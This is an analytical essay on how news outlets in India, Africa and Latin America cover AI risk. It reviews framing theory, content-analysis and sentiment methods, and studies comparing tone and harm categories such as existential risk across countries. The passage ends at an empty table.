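# How news media in India, Africa and Latin America cover the risks of AI

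## The claim about AI news in the Global South and how it can be tested

Most research on how news media cover artificial intelligence (AI) deals with the United States, Britain and a few other rich countries. A smaller and newer body of work looks at India, Africa and Latin America. A general claim associated with this work is that journalists in these places present AI mainly as a route to development, a threat to jobs or a new form of dependence on foreign companies, and that warnings of catastrophe reach their readers mostly in articles bought from international news agencies such as Reuters and AFP. The claim matters to international politics because governments are discussing how to control the most capable AI systems, and people who seldom read about a danger may see little reason to accept rules against it. Testing the claim requires splitting it into several smaller ones, which need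 quite different evidence.

### One story, two frames

Suppose a foreign company announces a data centre near Hyderabad, India, where it will run a new AI model that can work for days without supervision. One newspaper might print the headline "AI data centre to bring 3,000 jobs and ₹8,000 crore to Hyderabad". Another might print "Hyderabad centre to run AI that its makers may not be able to control". Both headlines could be accurate, but they use different news frames. A news frame is the angle a report gives a subject by selecting some aspects and leaving out others.

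The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account of framing in *Framing* (1993). He argued that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. In the first Hyderabad headline, the problem is a shortage of work and capital, which the company will help remedy. In the second, the company is the cause of the problem, and a reader might expect the article to propose outside testing or a delay.

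Much of a frame's effect comes from what it leaves out. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that one response would save 200 people, 72% chose it. Of those told that 400 would die under the same response, 22% did. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text may have no influence on the audience, because readers bring ideas of their own. A count of headlines in Indian newspapers is therefore evidence about the newspapers, and only indirectly about what Indians think.

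### Which risks count as catastrophic

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because that boundary moves as the technology improves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold of computing power. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, either through misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a biological weapon, or through loss of human control, such as nobody being able to shut down a system that pursues its own goals. Existential risk is the most extreme form, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. It entered ordinary news coverage partly through a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk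 Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records that the signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Other harms are more immediate and smaller in scale, though still serious for the people affected. Examples include lending algorithms that reject applicants of one caste or colour, fraud using cloned voices, and call centres that replace their staff. Counting news stories about different kinds of risk is difficult because official schemes classify them differently. The World Internet Conference puts catastrophic and existential risks in their own category, separate from crime, false information, failures of critical systems and slow effects on employment and education. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments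 set up after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, instead sorts risks by how the harm comes about. It therefore puts both scams and biological weapons under malicious use, and groups loss of control with chatbots that get facts wrong under malfunctions. A researcher who applied that scheme to a newspaper archive would find a fair number of stories about "malfunctions" but still not know how many were about loss of control.

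People also disagree about what counts as AI "safety". Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions that the 2025 edition had covered. In its foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. An Indian newspaper that reports on who gets left out of an AI welfare system is covering AI risk in his sense, even if it never mentions extinction.

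### How researchers count news

Content analysis is the systematic coding of a defined set of texts, by people or by software, so that features can be counted and compared. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, followed the usual steps on a large scale:

1. **Choose outlets and dates.** They took English-language news sites in six countries, India and South Africa among them, from January 2022 to October 2024.
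2. **Search by keyword.** Forty terms, from "chatbot" to "predictive policing", produced 921,057 links.
3. **Sample.** Restricting these to a list of recognised news sites left 178,172 links, from which they managed to download 31,252 articles.
4. **Code.** GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, marked the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised the negative effects and put each into one of seven risk categories.
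5. **Check.** The researchers coded some of the material by hand and compared the results.
6. **Count.** They ended with 12,385 articles that reported at least one negative effect, and worked out each category's share by country.

Searching for keywords would not be enough to identify coverage of AI risk, so a person or a program has to read the articles. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes a US financial news article that contained both "threat" and "artificial intelligence" but had nothing to do with AI risk. The threats were government actions against universities, and AI came up only because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had mentioned its "beneficial use".

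Coders can also misread articles, so careful studies have two people code the same articles independently and report how often they agree. The raw percentage overstates their reliability when the thing they are looking for is rare. If two coders each mark five of 100 articles as mentioning catastrophic risk, and three of those five are the same, they agree on 96 articles. But two people who each marked five articles at random would be expected to agree on 90.5. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable beyond chance. Here it is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is much less impressive than 96%, and all four disagreements are over articles that one coder marked as mentioning catastrophic risk, which are the ones that matter for the claim.

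Software classification is usually checked with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the program misses cases and when it flags false ones. Allaham and colleagues report 0.82 for picking out articles that mention an effect of AI and 0.90 for sorting the negative effects into categories. These are decent scores, but they don't fix problems with the categories themselves. The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published risk lists. Its system safety heading includes both AI that pursues its own goals and AI that is merely unreliable, while weapons capable of mass harm are grouped with fraud under another heading, so no column in the resulting table gives a separate count of catastrophic risk.

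A topic model is a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, and researchers then label the groups as themes. It might return one list that reads "investor, plant, hiring, crore" and another that reads "control, extinction, scientist, warn", which a researcher might name "investment" and "existential risk". Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, ran such a model on 3,560 articles from July 2023 to February 2024. The top words in its largest group, which held 1,089 articles, were the Portuguese stems for technology, company, data, development and human. After reading the ten most typical articles, they labelled the group as the use of AI at work. A second kind of model put only 266 articles in its work group and left about a thousand in a catch-all, and its largest theme was product launches and how-to guides. The two sets of groupings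 agreed only moderately. Which theme is largest therefore depends somewhat on the choice of model. Even a stable theme shows only the subject of the articles and not how they frame it, since an article about work may promise jobs, lament lost ones or explain how to write a better CV.

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of text as positive, negative or neutral in tone. "AI will create thousands of jobs" scores as positive and "AI could wipe out thousands of jobs" as negative. A program that counts gloomy words could wrongly score "Minister warns India must not miss the AI boom" as negative because it contains "warns" and "miss", though the headline is enthusiastic about AI. Newer studies use language models to judge tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two to rate 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published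 between January 2022 and September 2024. The study included 4,000 articles that were not about AI, which provide the baseline needed to tell whether a newspaper is more negative about AI than about other subjects.

Tone is a poor proxy for risk because a report of lay-offs and a report of possible extinction both score as negative. Entman raised a similar objection in 1993, criticising coders who counted positive and negative messages without considering which ones stood out to readers.

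### Four claims in one

The first claim is that development, jobs and dependency dominate the coverage. Testing it requires counting the frames used in all AI articles in each country, and doing the same in richer countries, because the press there can be hopeful about AI too. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that Rana and colleagues found that 86% of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers from 2016 to 2021 framed AI positively. Development, jobs and dependency also need separate counts, because excitement about investment, fear of unemployment and resentment of American technology companies are different attitudes, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

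Testing the claim that catastrophic risk is rarely covered requires a category that contains only catastrophic risk and a stated set of articles to measure it against. Twenty articles would be 1% of 2,000 articles on AI, but 5% of the 400 that reported any harm. The country percentages in Allaham and colleagues are shares of the articles that reported harm. The sample also needs to be large enough. They had 206 such articles from South Africa, so a theme present in 2% of them would appear in about four, and one busy week could double that number. The test also needs a comparison with coverage elsewhere, since the subject may be rare in the London and New York press as well.

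Word groups and tone scores cannot show whether the articles that do discuss catastrophe are mostly agency copy. Researchers have to check bylines and credit lines, or match texts across outlets to find syndicated copy, meaning an article written for one organisation and republished by another. Many analysts delete duplicate articles before they start counting, which can remove the evidence of syndication. Mentions of a foreign outlet are not enough either. "The New York Times" was the most common four-word phrase in the Brazilian articles, with 119 appearances, but Hernandes and Corsi found that some of these concerned the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, while others marked it as the source of the story. Foreign copy and agency copy also have to be counted separately, because the New York Times licenses its articles to others but is not a news agency.

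The last part of the claim is the inference that all this weakens the legitimacy of frontier AI governance. Legitimacy here means either an institution's right to make rules or the public's belief that it has that right. The inference could be false even if all three assertions about coverage are true, so counting newspaper articles can't establish it. Establishing it requires evidence about what people believe and whom they trust, and an argument about how much public awareness a legitimate institution needs.

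### Whose news gets counted

"Global South" is a loose label for the poorer or formerly colonised countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. They share some features; Bengio and colleagues, for instance, estimate that AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of all three regions. But the label can mislead badly when applied to news coverage. In the data of Allaham and colleagues, 29% of the Indian articles that reported a harm dealt with socioeconomic or environmental harms, compared with 45% of the South African ones, the highest share of the six countries. Pooling the two gives a "Global South" figure of 31%, which is close to the Indian figure because India supplied six times as many articles. Some ideas about AI are also shared beyond the region. Lupano and Orrù (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Perception*, expect national and language communities to hold different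 hopes and fears about AI, yet a chapter in the same volume, based on group discussions with ten Brazilian students, reports familiar global narratives.

The samples are even narrower than the country names suggest. Allaham and colleagues' Indian sample covers four websites, with about three-quarters of the articles coming from the Times of India and NDTV. Their South African sample covers three, with 72% of the articles coming from the Daily Maverick. Piper and Pearman's Indian sample covers three English-language dailies. Hundreds of millions of Indians read or watch the news in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and other languages. A search for English keywords misses all of that news, and nearly all news from Latin America.

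Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles on their filtered list, because the rest had disappeared from the web or required payment or registration. It is unclear how this affects the results. English-language dailies may well carry more foreign copy than regional-language papers do, so English samples would overstate how often Indian readers see stories about catastrophic risk. But if regional papers translate agency reports as a cheap way to fill their technology pages, English samples could understate it.

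## Automated comparisons of tone and topic in northern and southern newspapers

The most direct support for the idea that newspapers in poorer countries are hopeful about AI comes from studies that use software to score the tone of thousands of articles. *Weapon, Wonder or Both?* (2026), by Bárbara Farías Mota, a doctoral student in sociology in Berlin, fits this claim best. Published in Information, Communication & Society, it analyses 6,829 articles from 2010 to 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six from the Global North and six from the Global South. Her university, Freie Universität Berlin, summarises the result in its notice of the article, *Neue Publikation* (2026), as "fundamentally divergent narratives" about AI.

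*Power, Emotion and AI*, the abstract of a conference talk scheduled for August 2026, gives more of the numbers. It describes the same years and the same number of articles and outlets, so it almost certainly reports the same study rather than a second one confirming it. Bárbara Farias Mota's profile page at Freie Universität Berlin also lists a master's thesis, *Weapon or Wonder?*, which is probably an earlier version. Anyone collecting evidence that southern newspapers are hopeful about AI could easily count these as three studies.

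### Fifteen years of AI and politics

Farías Mota studied only articles about AI and politics. *Power, Emotion and AI* divides the coverage into three phases. From 2010 to 2016 newspapers wrote little on the subject. From 2017 to 2021 they wrote more, mainly because of fears that algorithms were interfering in elections. The university's notice puts the turning point in 2018, with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had used data from millions of Facebook accounts in political campaigns. ChatGPT dominated the last phase, from 2022 to 2024, and coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in two years. Any average over the whole period probably reflects the ChatGPT years more than the earlier ones.

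In *Power, Emotion and AI*, the largest themes identified with a topic model were the impact of social media (16.03%), the digital economy (12.54%) and the rivalry between the United States and China (11.41%), which together make up 40% of the total. The paper calls these themes frames, but themes from a topic model are closer to subjects. The percentages are for all twelve newspapers combined, so they cannot show whether southern papers cover the digital economy more than northern ones do.

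*Power, Emotion and AI* found a difference in tone between northern and southern newspapers. In "central" economies, which are technologically dominant, 41.7% of headlines were negative. In "peripheral" economies, which depend on technology from elsewhere, 51.5% of coverage was positive. Fear and distrust were characteristic of the northern articles, and anticipation of the southern ones.

Those two percentages are hard to compare because the North's 41.7% is a share of negative headlines and the South's 51.5% is a share of positive coverage. Northern headlines could be 41.7% negative and 40% positive, which would be close to an even split. If negative is the largest of the three categories in the North, as "predominantly negative" suggests, the positive share there must be below 41.7%. The gap in positive coverage would then be more than 9.8 points, but it could be 10 or 30. Up to 48.5%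 of southern coverage could also be negative, which is more than in the North. In that case southern newspapers would be less neutral rather than more hopeful, with larger shares of both positive and negative coverage. The two percentages allow this, though the abstract's description of the southern papers makes it unlikely.

The comparison is also less secure than the number of articles makes it look, because the claim is about regions and each region has only six newspapers. Suppose the share of positive articles varies between newspapers in the same region with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The average of six newspapers then has a standard error of 10/√6, or about 4 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 5.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly ±13 points. Ten thousand more articles from the same twelve newspapers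 would hardly shrink it. On these assumptions, a gap of ten points could easily result from including a couple of unusually positive newspapers, but a gap of 25 points probably could not. Neither the notice nor the abstract names the newspapers, so the southern result cannot be assigned to India, Africa or Latin America separately.

The figures also do not show that northern newspapers warn more about catastrophe. According to *Power, Emotion and AI*, the northern headlines emphasised surveillance and regulatory risk, and a newspaper could cover both very negatively without mentioning loss of control. Allaham and colleagues instead counted particular risks and found that priorities differ from country to country.

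### What a positive score can mean

Automated tone analysis would probably score a headline such as "Start-up launches AI tutor for rural schools" as positive, though the reporter may only have shortened the company's announcement. "Minister unveils plan to train a million young people in AI" would probably score as positive too, even in a newspaper whose editors think the plan is a waste of money. "AI has made our courts faster and fairer" does express approval of AI, but it would get much the same score. To learn whether a newspaper approves of AI, researchers have to check who is speaking in each article and whether anyone disagrees with them.

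Sentiment programs can also score a warning as good news. Gelhay's (2025) master's thesis, *How do the sentiments expressed in press article headlines about the future*, compared headlines published between 2010 and 2025 in the Guardian, the New York Times and the English-language Asian press. Gelhay used VADER, a program that looks up each word in a dictionary of scores from −4 to +4, adjusts the scores for features such as negation and emphasis, and adds them up. VADER then divides the total *s* by √(*s*² + 15) to get a figure between −1 and 1. Researchers conventionally treat anything above 0.05 as positive.

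If "win" and "freedom" each scored +2 in the invented headline "AI could win its freedom from human control, scientist says", and the other words scored nothing, the total would be 4 and the final score would be 4/√31, or about 0.72. Most people would read the headline as a warning about loss of control, but it would be counted as strongly positive. This particular error might be rare, but stories about catastrophic risk are rare too, so even a few such mistakes could distort a study's findings about them.

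Language models that take account of context would usually get that headline right. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) used one called RoBERTa on 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023. But a score from such a model doesn't show what a headline is positive about. One Times of India headline in the data was "Samsung bans use of ChatGPT and other AI tools for employees". That is bad news for OpenAI and perhaps good news for anyone who worries about leaked company secrets. Another headline, from the South China Morning Post, combined good reviews for a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu with a jump in Baidu's share price. A positive score for that headline might reflect the stock market news more than the news about AI.

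The mix of subjects also affects the average tone. Xian and colleagues found that business stories were more positive than stories about regulation and security, which ranged from neutral to negative. A newspaper can therefore get a more positive score by printing more business news. Suppose that in both North and South, 60% of business articles and 20% of regulation articles are positive. If a northern newspaper prints equal numbers of each, 40% of its articles will be positive. If a southern newspaper prints four business articles for every one about regulation, 52% will be positive, even though both newspapers cover each subject in the same tone.

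Such a gap would still be meaningful, because a newspaper that mostly covers AI in its business pages presents AI as a matter of business, which is part of the general claim. But it would be a difference in what the newspapers cover, not in how optimistic they are about it. To separate the two, Farías Mota's data would have to show tone within each topic, for instance whether southern newspapers are more hopeful than northern ones when both write about the US–China rivalry. The relationship between topic and tone may also vary between newspapers. Gelhay expected headlines about ethics to be more negative than headlines about the economy, and found this in the Guardian but not in the New York Times.

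### Whether dependency produces hope

*Power, Emotion and AI* attributes the difference in tone to the unequal distribution of technology. On this account, news coverage lends legitimacy to scepticism and regulation where technological power is concentrated, and to hopes of development where a country depends on others for its technology. One possible explanation is that a government without large AI companies of its own wants to catch up and talks about what AI will bring, while local firms make money by selling or adapting foreign systems, so journalists who cover both hear mostly about opportunities. In a country that is home to the large AI companies, journalists may see the companies' power at close range, and courts and legislators can do something about it.

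In its notice, Freie Universität Berlin makes the point about dependency but also gives a slightly different reason, that North and South are at different stages of adopting AI. It puts the rate of adoption in the North at roughly twice that in the South. If southern newspapers are hopeful because AI is still new to their readers, the hope should fade as people get used to AI and its failures, whereas hope that comes from their countries' dependency should last as long as the dependency does.

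The history of northern coverage fits the idea of stages better. In earlier work that Xian and colleagues review, Fast and Horvitz found that New York Times coverage of AI had been consistently optimistic over thirty years, and Garvey and Maskal found mostly positive reporting between 1956 and 2018 in outlets including the Associated Press and Reuters. Nguyen and Hekman, by contrast, found a growing critical tone in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. The United States led the world in AI for most of that time, so technological dominance cannot by itself make coverage negative. Gelhay also found that sentiment fell between 2010 and 2025 as AI became more visible, though a decline across all the newspapers combined would not show that sentiment also fell in the Asian ones.

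Those earlier studies disagree, which is a problem for either explanation. They cover different outlets and periods and use different methods. One found the New York Times optimistic and another found it increasingly critical, so a difference between six northern and six southern newspapers might also depend on these choices.

### Other reasons for hopeful coverage

One alternative is that tone depends on whom journalists quote. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. All three newspapers come from the country with the most powerful AI industry, so dependence on foreign technology cannot explain this difference. If southern newsrooms relied more on companies for comment, their coverage would be more hopeful even if people in their countries were not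 especially hopeful about AI.

Some evidence suggests that companies feature prominently in southern coverage. Hernandes and Corsi's study of 13 Brazilian outlets found that names connected with industry dominated. But this is hardly unique to the South. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes a commercial study by Carma, a media monitoring company, of 12,000 articles from 37 markets in 2025. Chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive group of commentators, and 57% of the coverage was positive overall. Carma also surveyed the public and found that the media overstated the public's excitement in most of the markets surveyed. Sources could explain the gap only if southern newspapers quoted executives more often than northern ones do, or quoted fewer critics alongside them. Counting these quotations would be fairly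 easy and more informative than calculating another average of tone.

Press releases are an extreme case because the company writes the whole text. About 12% of the items Xian and colleagues collected came from two services that distribute company announcements, with 1,921 from PR Newswire and 1,155 from Business Wire. One is headlined "Treehouse Adopts AI to Help Students Prepare for the Next Great Technology Wave". Xian and colleagues classified these items as American local and specialised news, where they make up 39% of that category, so they probably make the American press look more positive than it is. In other samples the bias might be in the opposite direction. A newspaper short of staff may print a company's announcement almost unchanged under a reporter's name, and a sentiment program would count it as ordinary journalism. Finding these articles requires comparing their text with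 the companies' announcements.

The type of newspaper also matters. In Xian and colleagues' international category, the five largest contributors are all Indian: the Times of India, the Indian Express, Mint, the news agency IANS and the Financial Express. Mint and the Financial Express are business newspapers. The Wall Street Journal supplies 60% of the articles from American national outlets. A comparison of India and the United States based on these data would therefore largely be a comparison of business journalists in the two countries, and readers might learn little from it about the Hindi press or American local papers. The later conference version has the more accurate title *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*.

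Gelhay's thesis shows how much the choice of outlets can affect a comparison. It finds the English-language Asian press markedly more positive than the Guardian and the New York Times, and treats this as confirmation that the Global South is more optimistic. But Asia's English-language newspapers include some from Singapore and Japan, which are rich, and from China, the main technological rival of the United States. If those newspapers are hopeful too, dependency does not explain the hope. The thesis also found that neutral headlines were the most common, so many articles express neither hope nor fear, despite the marked difference in average tone.

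Location is a simpler explanation than dependency for the difference in tone, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the United States, and many of the lawsuits, legislative hearings and staff revolts involving them happen there. For the New York Times, those are local stories. A newspaper in Lagos or Lima may hear from the same companies mainly when they launch a product or sign an agreement with the government. Its coverage would then be more positive even if its journalists were just as sceptical. A weak form of the structural explanation still holds, because this difference is a consequence of the unequal distribution of technology. But a difference in tone is not enough to support the stronger form, in which dependent societies place their hopes in AI and their newspapers express those hopes.

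### Countries instead of blocs

Comparisons of individual newspapers and countries do not fit the division into North and South well. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study of the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also more nuanced and critical reporting than earlier accounts of media hype had suggested. Brazil depends heavily on foreign AI, so Folha's critical reporting counts somewhat against the view that dependency makes newspapers hopeful. But Folha is only one newspaper, and a national broadsheet with educated readers may have more in common with the New York Times than with a Brazilian tabloid, in which case the type of newspaper would again matter more than the country.

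*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* compares British, American, Chinese and Indian newspapers. Newspapers in all four countries drew on the same utopian and dystopian ideas, but particular hopes and fears were more common in some countries than in others, in line with each country's political and economic stakes in AI. This supports the idea that a country's position affects its news, but not a scheme with only two positions. China has powerful AI companies and a government that wants to overtake the United States, while Britain has a strong research base and relies on American firms for much of its technology. Both would be hard to place on a single scale from dominance to dependency.

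A study of newspapers from more countries, perhaps twelve, could properly test whether dependence on foreign technology explains hopeful coverage of AI. Researchers could rank the countries by how much they rely on foreign chips, cloud computing and AI models, then check whether hopeful frames become more common as reliance increases. If dependence explains the coverage, India should also look more like other dependent countries than like equally poor countries that are less dependent. Twelve is still a small number, and countries that import their AI also tend to be poorer and have smaller newsrooms, so a correlation alone would not rule out other explanations.

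A better test would compare how newspapers in many countries covered a single event, such as the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. This would remove most differences in subject and timing. Researchers could compare business dailies only with each other, exclude articles copied from press releases, and record whom each article quotes. If newspapers in dependent countries remained more hopeful under these conditions, the structural explanation would be much more convincing.

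## Automated counts of which AI risks are reported

Unlike tone scores, counts of the harms that articles describe can distinguish lay-offs from extinction, provided the two are in separate categories. Allaham and colleagues made such a count for six countries, including India and South Africa. An earlier preprint by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered 27 countries and used different categories, including existential risk. Both samples run from January 2022 to October 2024.

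### From articles to harms

For the six-country study, researchers searched for 31 common AI phrases from New York Times articles and nine from press reports on 529 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The list includes "A.I.", the New York Times spelling, but not "AI", the spelling most other newspapers use. Most articles on the subject probably also say "artificial intelligence" or "ChatGPT" somewhere, so the search may have missed few of them.

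GPT-4o classified 20,935 of the 31,252 downloaded articles as describing some effect of AI, good or bad. It then summarized each negative effect in one sentence, which produced a list of 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles, or about three per article. It assigned each harm to one of the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. If an article reports that a bank's new AI system keeps breaking down and that the bank has dismissed 200 staff, GPT-4o should list two harms, one under system safety and the other under socioeconomic harm. The article then counts once in each domain, which is why a country's percentages add up to more than 100.

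The researchers compared 50 articles with their summaries and found problems in two. They also sorted 300 harms by hand. GPT-4o's F1 scores against their answers ranged from 0.76 for human–computer interaction to 1.00 for system safety. But these checks mostly concern American news. American outlets supplied 65% of the harms, so a random 300 would contain about 26 from India and five from South Africa, too few to show much about how well GPT-4o reads South African news.

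Allaham and colleagues write that they gave GPT-4o the repository's subdomains to choose from, but the prompt in their appendix lists 32 other labels, such as "ai_incompetence" and "existential_threats", with no rule for converting them into seven domains. The same prompt appears in the 27-country preprint, so they may have reprinted the wrong one. If they did use it, they have separate counts of existential threats for India and South Africa, which would be worth publishing.

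### Two southern countries, two patterns

The table shows, for each country, the percentage of harm-reporting articles that mention each kind of harm. The percentages are based on 1,255 articles from India, 206 from South Africa, 2,114 from Britain and 7,983 from the United States.

| Kind of harm | India | South Africa | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 28.9 | 44.7 | 36.8 | 37.4 |
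| Malicious actors and misuse | 34.6 | 32.5 | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15.5 | 24.3 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 14.8 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Misinformation | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.4 | 19.5 |
| Privacy and security | 15.9 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Human–computer interaction | 8.2 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 |

India and South Africa are at opposite ends on socioeconomic harm, nearly 16 points apart, and also on discrimination, with Britain and the United States in between on both. Malicious use is the most common category in India and Britain, while socioeconomic harm is the most common in South Africa and the United States. These differences suggest that the press of the Global South does not share a distinct way of covering AI risk.

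Chance is an unlikely explanation for the socioeconomic gap. If the articles were random draws from each country's coverage, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±7 points. The two-point difference in malicious use is well within its own margin. (Both countries held general elections in 2024, and election deepfakes probably account for some of the articles in that category.)

The researchers tested each category with a chi-square test, which compares the number of articles in each country with the number expected if every country had the same share. The result for socioeconomic harm was highly significant, but it does not show a North–South difference. India accounts for about half of the test statistic, with 363 such articles against an expected 454. Israel, a rich country with a large technology industry, accounts for another quarter and also has fewer than expected.

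India's figures are at least two points lower than South Africa's in four of the seven rows. This is partly because Indian articles describe fewer kinds of harm on average, 1.3 compared with 1.6 in South Africa. They may be shorter, or more often about a single incident. Dividing by the total number of category mentions instead of the number of articles removes this effect. The socioeconomic gap then shrinks from 16 points to six, and the shares for system safety are nearly equal, at 11.0% in India, 11.4% in South Africa and 11.8% in Britain.

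Allaham and colleagues suggest that the importance of social justice in African countries may explain South Africa's emphasis on socioeconomic harm, and that debates since apartheid may explain its emphasis on discrimination. They add that they lack the local expertise to be sure. The choice of outlets may also explain the emphasis. Most of the South African articles come from the Daily Maverick, a website that publishes many investigations and opinion pieces, while the Indian articles come mostly from a mass-market daily and a television broadcaster. Because one website dominates the South African sample, it is impossible to tell whether the emphasis reflects the country or that website's editors.

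The large South African figure also does not show how often newspapers present AI as a threat to jobs. The socioeconomic category covers unemployment and inequality, but also the concentration of power in a few companies, the devaluation of artists' work, races between AI developers, weak regulation and the electricity that data centres use. An article about dependence on American cloud providers and an article about redundant call-centre workers would both count towards it. Jobs and dependency are separate themes in the general claim, but this category combines them.

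### Why "system safety" does not measure catastrophe

The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covers ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control, so an article counted under it need not be about catastrophic risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024), by Peter Slattery and colleagues, splits its seven domains into 24 subdomains. Those under system safety also include dangerous capabilities, decisions that nobody can explain and the welfare of AI systems.

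An article about a delivery robot that stops in heavy rain counts toward the category just as much as one about a scientist's warning that AI could escape human control. India's 14.8% could therefore consist entirely of articles about malfunctions like the robot's.

Two newspapers could have the same system safety score even if only one of them ever mentioned catastrophe. The American articles show that this is a practical problem. Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by political leaning and found that, within the system safety category, left-leaning outlets wrote about things like ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that could wipe out humanity or take control of civilisation.

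Other domains also include some catastrophic risks. Biological weapons come under malicious use, and a few articles in left-leaning American outlets about AI advising terrorist groups on them were classified there. Handing key decisions over to machines comes under human–computer interaction, and a race between developers that leads them to release unsafe systems comes under socioeconomic harm. *The AI risk repository* allows a risk to belong to several domains, but GPT-4o had to choose one for each harm. A warning that AI could design a new virus might fall under malicious use or dangerous capabilities, depending on whether the sentence mentions a terrorist.

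The system safety category gives only a rough upper limit on the number of articles that warn about loss of control. If GPT-4o put every such warning in that category, at most 186 articles in the Indian sample and 38 in the South African sample contain one. The true numbers could be far lower. The category's share of articles also doesn't clearly separate India and South Africa from richer countries. Australia's share, 14.4%, is slightly below India's, and South Africa's would match Britain's with one more article.

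### Existential risk in 27 countries

The preprint comes closer to the question because it has a separate category for existential risk. The researchers began with a list of AI risks compiled from eight government policies and 16 company policies, and two of them independently sorted 1,060 harms from the news using this list. Many harms did not fit, so the researchers added 16 categories, including one for the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.97. They classified 38 of the 1,060 harms as existential risks.

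GPT-4o then sorted all 47,731 harms, which came from 16,312 of the 42,853 articles in the sample. The researchers merged the labels into twelve broad categories to make regions easier to compare. GPT-4o's overall F1 score on these categories was only 0.60, so they reported results for the six it identified best. One of the six was existential risk, for which GPT-4o found about 36 of the 38 cases in the hand-sorted sample and wrongly flagged about 12 others. That is decent, and slightly surprising, because the printed prompt defines existential threats in terms of unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying error. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the label instead of the definition.

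Societal risks, which include job losses, fraud and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles that reported harm. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9%, cognitive risks such as over-reliance in 14.2%, and unsafe content in 8.3%. Existential risk appeared in 7.2%, and Allaham and colleagues call it "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of the reporting. Environmental risk appeared in 1.9%.

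Existential risk's rank depends on which categories the researchers kept. Among all twelve, it is ninth by number of harms, behind categories such as system failures, inadequate regulation and false information, though GPT-4o's counts for the dropped categories are less reliable. The 7.2% is probably a little high. Correcting for the error rates in the hand-sorted sample would lower it to roughly 6%, although those rates apply to single harms and not to whole articles. But the category leaves out catastrophes that would not end civilisation. For example, chatbots that explain how to build chemical or biological weapons count as unsafe content, alongside hate speech and sexual images.

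For Africa, the regional results give some support to the claim about catastrophic risk. Existential risk had a lower share there than in any other region, below North America's 6.7%, and societal risks had their highest share, 55.6%. In Asia, societal risks appeared in 48.6% of the articles and legal risks in 29.5%, well below the share for legal risks in other regions. Asia's share for existential risk fell between Africa's and the highest, 9.0%, in Europe and the Middle East.

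Extinction made up a smaller share of the stories about AI harm that English-language readers in Africa saw, but the subject was rare everywhere, including in the countries where most of the warnings originate. In the United States, about seven in every hundred articles on the harms of AI covered existential risk. The African share can therefore be at most about seven percentage points lower, and the gap is probably smaller. This is weak evidence that southern newspapers in particular neglect the subject.

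The African and Asian samples also represent their continents unevenly. Nigeria supplied 55% of the African articles, South Africa 29%, Kenya 14% and Uganda the remaining 2%. If African outlets reported harm about as often as the whole sample did, there were roughly 650 African articles about harm, and existential risk came up in no more than 43 of them. India supplied 48% of the Asian articles, but the rest came from countries as different as Japan, Pakistan, China and Russia, so the Asian figures can't be used as figures for India.

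### Shares of harm stories and shares of all AI news

All the percentages so far are shares of the articles that report a harm, although Allaham and colleagues call the denominator in the six-country study "the total number of articles from that country". Dividing by the number of all AI news articles instead can reverse a comparison.

The preprint lists how many articles the team downloaded from each country. For the six countries in the later study, these counts add up to exactly 31,252, so the two studies almost certainly used the same articles. Together, the studies give both denominators.

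| | India | South Africa | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
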